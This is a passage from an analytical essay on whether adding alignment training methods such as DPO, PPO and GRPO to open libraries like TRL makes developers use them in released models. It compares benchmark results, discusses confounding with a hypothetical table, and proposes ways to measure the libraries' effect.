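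$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is 0, whatever $a$ is. A model that gives answer 1 every time has a loss of zero, and so does a model that gives answer 1 a tenth of the time and answer 3, which nobody rated, the rest of the time. PPO avoids the second model because its KL penalty becomes infinite for an answer that the reference model would never give. A real reference model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the example exaggerates the problem, but it shows where the probability can go when DPO pushes down a rejected answer.

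They then trained Llama 2 7B with PPO and DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons, DPO's better in 30%, and the two equal in 28%. The gap was wider on two other tasks. "Iterative DPO" in the table repeats DPO on new answers from the latest model, which brings it closer to reinforcement learning.

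| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness score relative to a public baseline | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Pass rate on competitive programming, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

DPO made the model safe only after the team did extra SFT and removed many of the preference pairs. Without those steps, 55.4% of its answers were safe. The programming result is more striking because DPO left a capable model writing meaningless code.

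Xu and colleagues had reasons to get PPO right, since they were also building their own RLHF system. They started from the PPO in Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat. Their first version beat the SFT model on HH-RLHF but did worse on APPS, a set of programming problems. On the introductory problems, the SFT model solved 38.6% and PPO with a small batch solved 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages brought PPO up to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A team that took PPO from a library in 2023 and ran it once on problems like these could reasonably have concluded that it made the model worse.

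Ai2's researchers ran their own comparison of DPO and PPO on Tülu 2 models. In the early results that Lambert presented, changing the preference data from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback improved the model more than adding DPO had, and changing from DPO to PPO improved it further. Lambert concluded in his slides, "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why." In the final results, PPO was ahead of DPO by 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, but behind by 2.5 on truthfulness. OpenRLHF's developers also found PPO slightly ahead in their own test, though they were promoting a library built around PPO.

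So PPO was usually a little better when skilled practitioners ran it, but DPO needed much less compute. At Ai2, a 70B policy and a 70B reward model barely fitted on 512 TPU cores, the same number that had trained Tülu 2's 70B model with DPO in a week. Reinforcement learning also required generating answers, which Lambert found very slow on that hardware without a dedicated inference engine.

Ai2 put DPO into Tülu 3 six months after its own researchers had measured PPO's advantage, and that choice is the best evidence on why people used DPO. An advantage of a few points evidently wasn't worth the cost and risk of running PPO at 405 billion parameters. In May 2024, Lambert had predicted that people would train more DPO models than anything else, because DPO was extremely simple to implement and worked well with existing distributed-training libraries.

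His second reason refers to software such as DeepSpeed, which splits a model across GPUs, and not necessarily to TRL. Such software handles a DPO run much like an SFT run, so a team that could already do SFT could do DPO with little extra engineering. PPO had its own library early on but still didn't spread. CarperAI, which published trlX, trained StableVicuna with PPO in spring 2023, and Lambert lists it as the first open RLHF model. Half a year later, Tunstall and colleagues described Xwin-LM as one of the few open models trained with PPO.

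DPO's compute advantage has since shrunk. GRPO with a checking program avoids most of PPO's extra models, and it works on the mathematics and coding tasks where DPO did worst. In his November 2026 slides, Lambert says large-scale reinforcement learning became the centre of the recipe with DeepSeek R1 in 2025. The newest recipes train several specialist models and distil them into one. DPO now has a smaller role, as one of several training stages in models such as Olmo 3. TRL still supports it, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* was in the library's current documentation in August 2026.

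### GRPO went from a company to the libraries

DeepSeek was using GRPO in its own models before most people outside the company had heard of it. It described the method in *DeepSeekMath* in early 2024, then used it for DeepSeek-V3 at the end of that year and for R1 in January 2025.

The libraries quickly added versions of GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, which a student with a few GPUs could then run. By March 2025 university groups were using verl's implementation, and by the time TRL reached its first stable version, Hugging Face described the library by three methods: SFT, GRPO and DPO.

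For almost a year, anyone could have read the GRPO paper and written the code, but few did. Adoption rose quickly after R1 came out in January 2025, even though the algorithm was the same, because people had seen a model trained with it match the best reasoning models of the time at a cost that DeepSeek had published.

Comparing RLOO with GRPO suggests that library support doesn't decide which methods companies adopt. *Back to Basics* proposed RLOO for language models in the same year that GRPO appeared. The methods are closely related, and Hugging Face keeps both in the stable part of TRL. Yet DeepSeek and Microsoft AI both report using GRPO, while RLOO appears mostly in research papers. Quality doesn't easily explain the difference, because Wan and colleagues got better results from RLOO when they trained web-research agents. The most likely explanation is that GRPO became well known through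 DeepSeek's R1.

The best-documented deployments of GRPO also ran on the companies' own code. DeepSeek had no outside library to use, and Microsoft AI wrote Rocket after finding the open libraries unsuitable. ByteDance and Zhipu trained released models with libraries they publish, but they wrote those libraries for their own use, and GRPO is in them because the companies decided to train with it. Libraries have spread GRPO to universities and small companies, but it is harder to show that they have carried it into any widely used model.

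### Where SteerLM and Safe RLHF stopped

A method built for safety or control would be a better test for alignment research. NVIDIA's SteerLM, which trains models on graded answers, got further into use than most. NVIDIA released a 13B Llama 2 model trained with it, and in 2024 Lambert listed that model among those that challenged DPO. NVIDIA also added SteerLM to NeMo-Aligner that year.

That library's successor doesn't list SteerLM, and no company other than NVIDIA appears to have reported deploying the method. Every step happened inside NVIDIA, which invented SteerLM and owned the library, so packaging may have kept the method in use there for a while without spreading it elsewhere. It is also possible that NVIDIA found reinforcement learning better.

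Safe RLHF never entered the large libraries, but other researchers still used parts of it. The Peking University team released a model, Beaver, along with its preference data and the models it used to score helpfulness and harm, and Xu and colleagues used all of these. Beaver is the "public baseline" in the earlier table, and the scores come from the Peking team's models.

Xu and colleagues, however, dropped the central idea, a separate limit on average harm. They merged the helpfulness and safety labels into one preference, so that the more helpful answer won if both were safe and the safer one won otherwise, and then ran ordinary PPO. Their model, trained from the first Llama 7B, gave safe answers 98.6% of the time, compared with 89.6% for Beaver, and scored slightly higher on helpfulness.

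That is one comparison by a team that had tuned its PPO carefully, and better tuning may explain much of the gap. Still, it offers a reason unrelated to packaging for Safe RLHF's absence from released models. A developer who can get a safer and more helpful model from existing PPO code has little reason to add two more models to the training run. A single preference can't provide an explicit limit on harm that a developer could state and audit, but so far few developers seem to have wanted one enough to train the extra models.

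### The argument that packaging leads to deployment

People who build these libraries, or fund them for safety reasons, often assume that adding a method makes developers more likely to use it in real models. The argument has four premises:

1. A ready-made trainer makes a method cheaper to try.
2. When a method is cheaper, more teams try it, including teams that release models.
3. Some of those trials go well, and the team releases a model that uses the method.
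4. Without the trainer, that team would have used something else.

Libraries save teams work, but the amount varies by method. For DPO, a library saves a team from writing a short loss function and the data handling that many people have got wrong. For PPO, it saves months of work. If this saving drove adoption, libraries should have helped PPO most, but open models in 2023 and 2024 adopted DPO instead.

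The second premise holds for individuals, universities and small companies, who make up most of a library's users, but it is much weaker for the largest developers. They have engineers who can write their own trainers, and sometimes they have to because the public code doesn't work with their hardware or at their scale. Ai2 is far smaller than Microsoft, but it too wrote its own DPO trainer when TRL didn't suit its chips.

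Zephyr is enough to establish the third premise. The dispute is about the fourth, which the known cases give little support. The Zephyr team included people who wrote TRL's trainer, and they could presumably have trained the model with a private script. Ivison and colleagues chose DPO because the method itself was simple, and they used their own implementation.

Packaging and deployment may have a common cause. A simple method is easy to add to a library and also easy for a company to implement itself, so packaged methods will appear in deployed models more often even if packaging has no effect. Methods that work well or that a famous model has used are also more likely to be both packaged and deployed.

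A made-up example shows how much libraries can seem to affect deployment even when they have no effect. Suppose researchers publish 40 methods, of which 10 are strong and 30 weak. Maintainers package 80% of the strong methods and 20% of the weak ones. Companies deploy half of the strong methods and 5% of the weak ones, without consulting any library.

| | Strong methods | Weak methods | Expected deployments | Deployment rate |
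|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a library | 8 | 6 | 4.3 | 31% |
| Not in a library | 2 | 24 | 2.2 | 8% |

Packaged methods reach deployed models more than three times as often, although in this example the library has no effect at all.

The record of real methods fits neither a strict rule that packaging is needed nor one that it is enough:

| | Developers report using it in major models | Little or no sign of use in major models |
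|---|---|---|
| General libraries have a trainer for it | PPO, DPO, GRPO | ORPO, SteerLM, most DPO variants |
| General libraries have no trainer for it | Constitutional AI, deliberative alignment | Safe RLHF, debate |

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI and used it for Claude, and OpenAI uses deliberative alignment for its reasoning models. Each company invented the method it deployed, so it needed no outside help. The opposite corner of the table holds SimPO, ORPO, IPO and several more methods from 2023 and 2024, which Geng and Lambert list under the heading "Algorithm Zoo". Open models kept using DPO with better data. Companies that say little about their training may be using any of these methods, so the table can't show whether being in a library leads to deployment.

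A library can influence deployed models even if the companies building them never run its code. It makes small experiments easier to run, researchers publish what they learn, and companies copy the findings into their own software. For example, TRL's trainer let a small team discover in a few hours that DPO worked with a very low learning rate, and Ai2 then used that rate at ten times the scale for Tülu 2. Lambert similarly says that DPO made it much easier to get into alignment research, though academics still lacked the human data that companies have.

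This indirect effect seems the most likely one, but it may do less for safety methods, because cheap experiments help a method only if a small team can show that it works. A team can show the value of a learning rate for chat models in an afternoon on a public benchmark, but a limit on harm, or a way of supervising models on tasks that people can't check, may need tests that no small team can afford.

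### Evidence that would separate the library from the method

The simplest improvement would be for developers to name both the software and the algorithm used at each stage of training, as Ai2 does. Most company reports name at most the algorithm. Readers could then count how many deployed models were trained with library code, though the count would miss models that libraries influenced indirectly through published recipes.

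Copied settings could reveal part of a method's route from a library into a deployed model. A learning rate of $1.41 \times 10^{-5}$ or a DPO $\beta$ of 0.1 in a company's report would suggest that someone began from TRL's examples. A team may change these values during tuning, so their absence would not show that it started elsewhere.

Changes in the libraries also create something close to an experiment. Hugging Face moved PPO to the experimental part of TRL, while OpenRLHF kept it as a core method. Researchers could count new PPO models on the Hugging Face site before and after the move, separating those trained with TRL from the rest. A fall in the TRL group alone would indicate that the library's decision changed which methods people used, provided TRL users didn't switch to OpenRLHF. A fall in both groups would mean that interest in PPO was declining anyway. Hugging Face made the move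 partly because of low use, so the count would need to start well before it.

Comparing pairs of similar methods would also help. RLOO and GRPO had the same library support but not the same success, which is evidence against a strong library effect. It would also be useful to compare two losses with similar published results, only one of which got a trainer. Maintainers could create such pairs by choosing at random which of several comparable methods to package first. This would take little extra effort, since they already have more proposals than they can maintain.

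These would measure the effect on people who publish their models. For a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, outsiders would need to know which papers and public code its engineers tried before settling on a recipe, including the ones they rejected. An engineer who left could describe this in general terms without giving away the recipe, and a few such accounts would be better evidence on premise four than another year of download counts.
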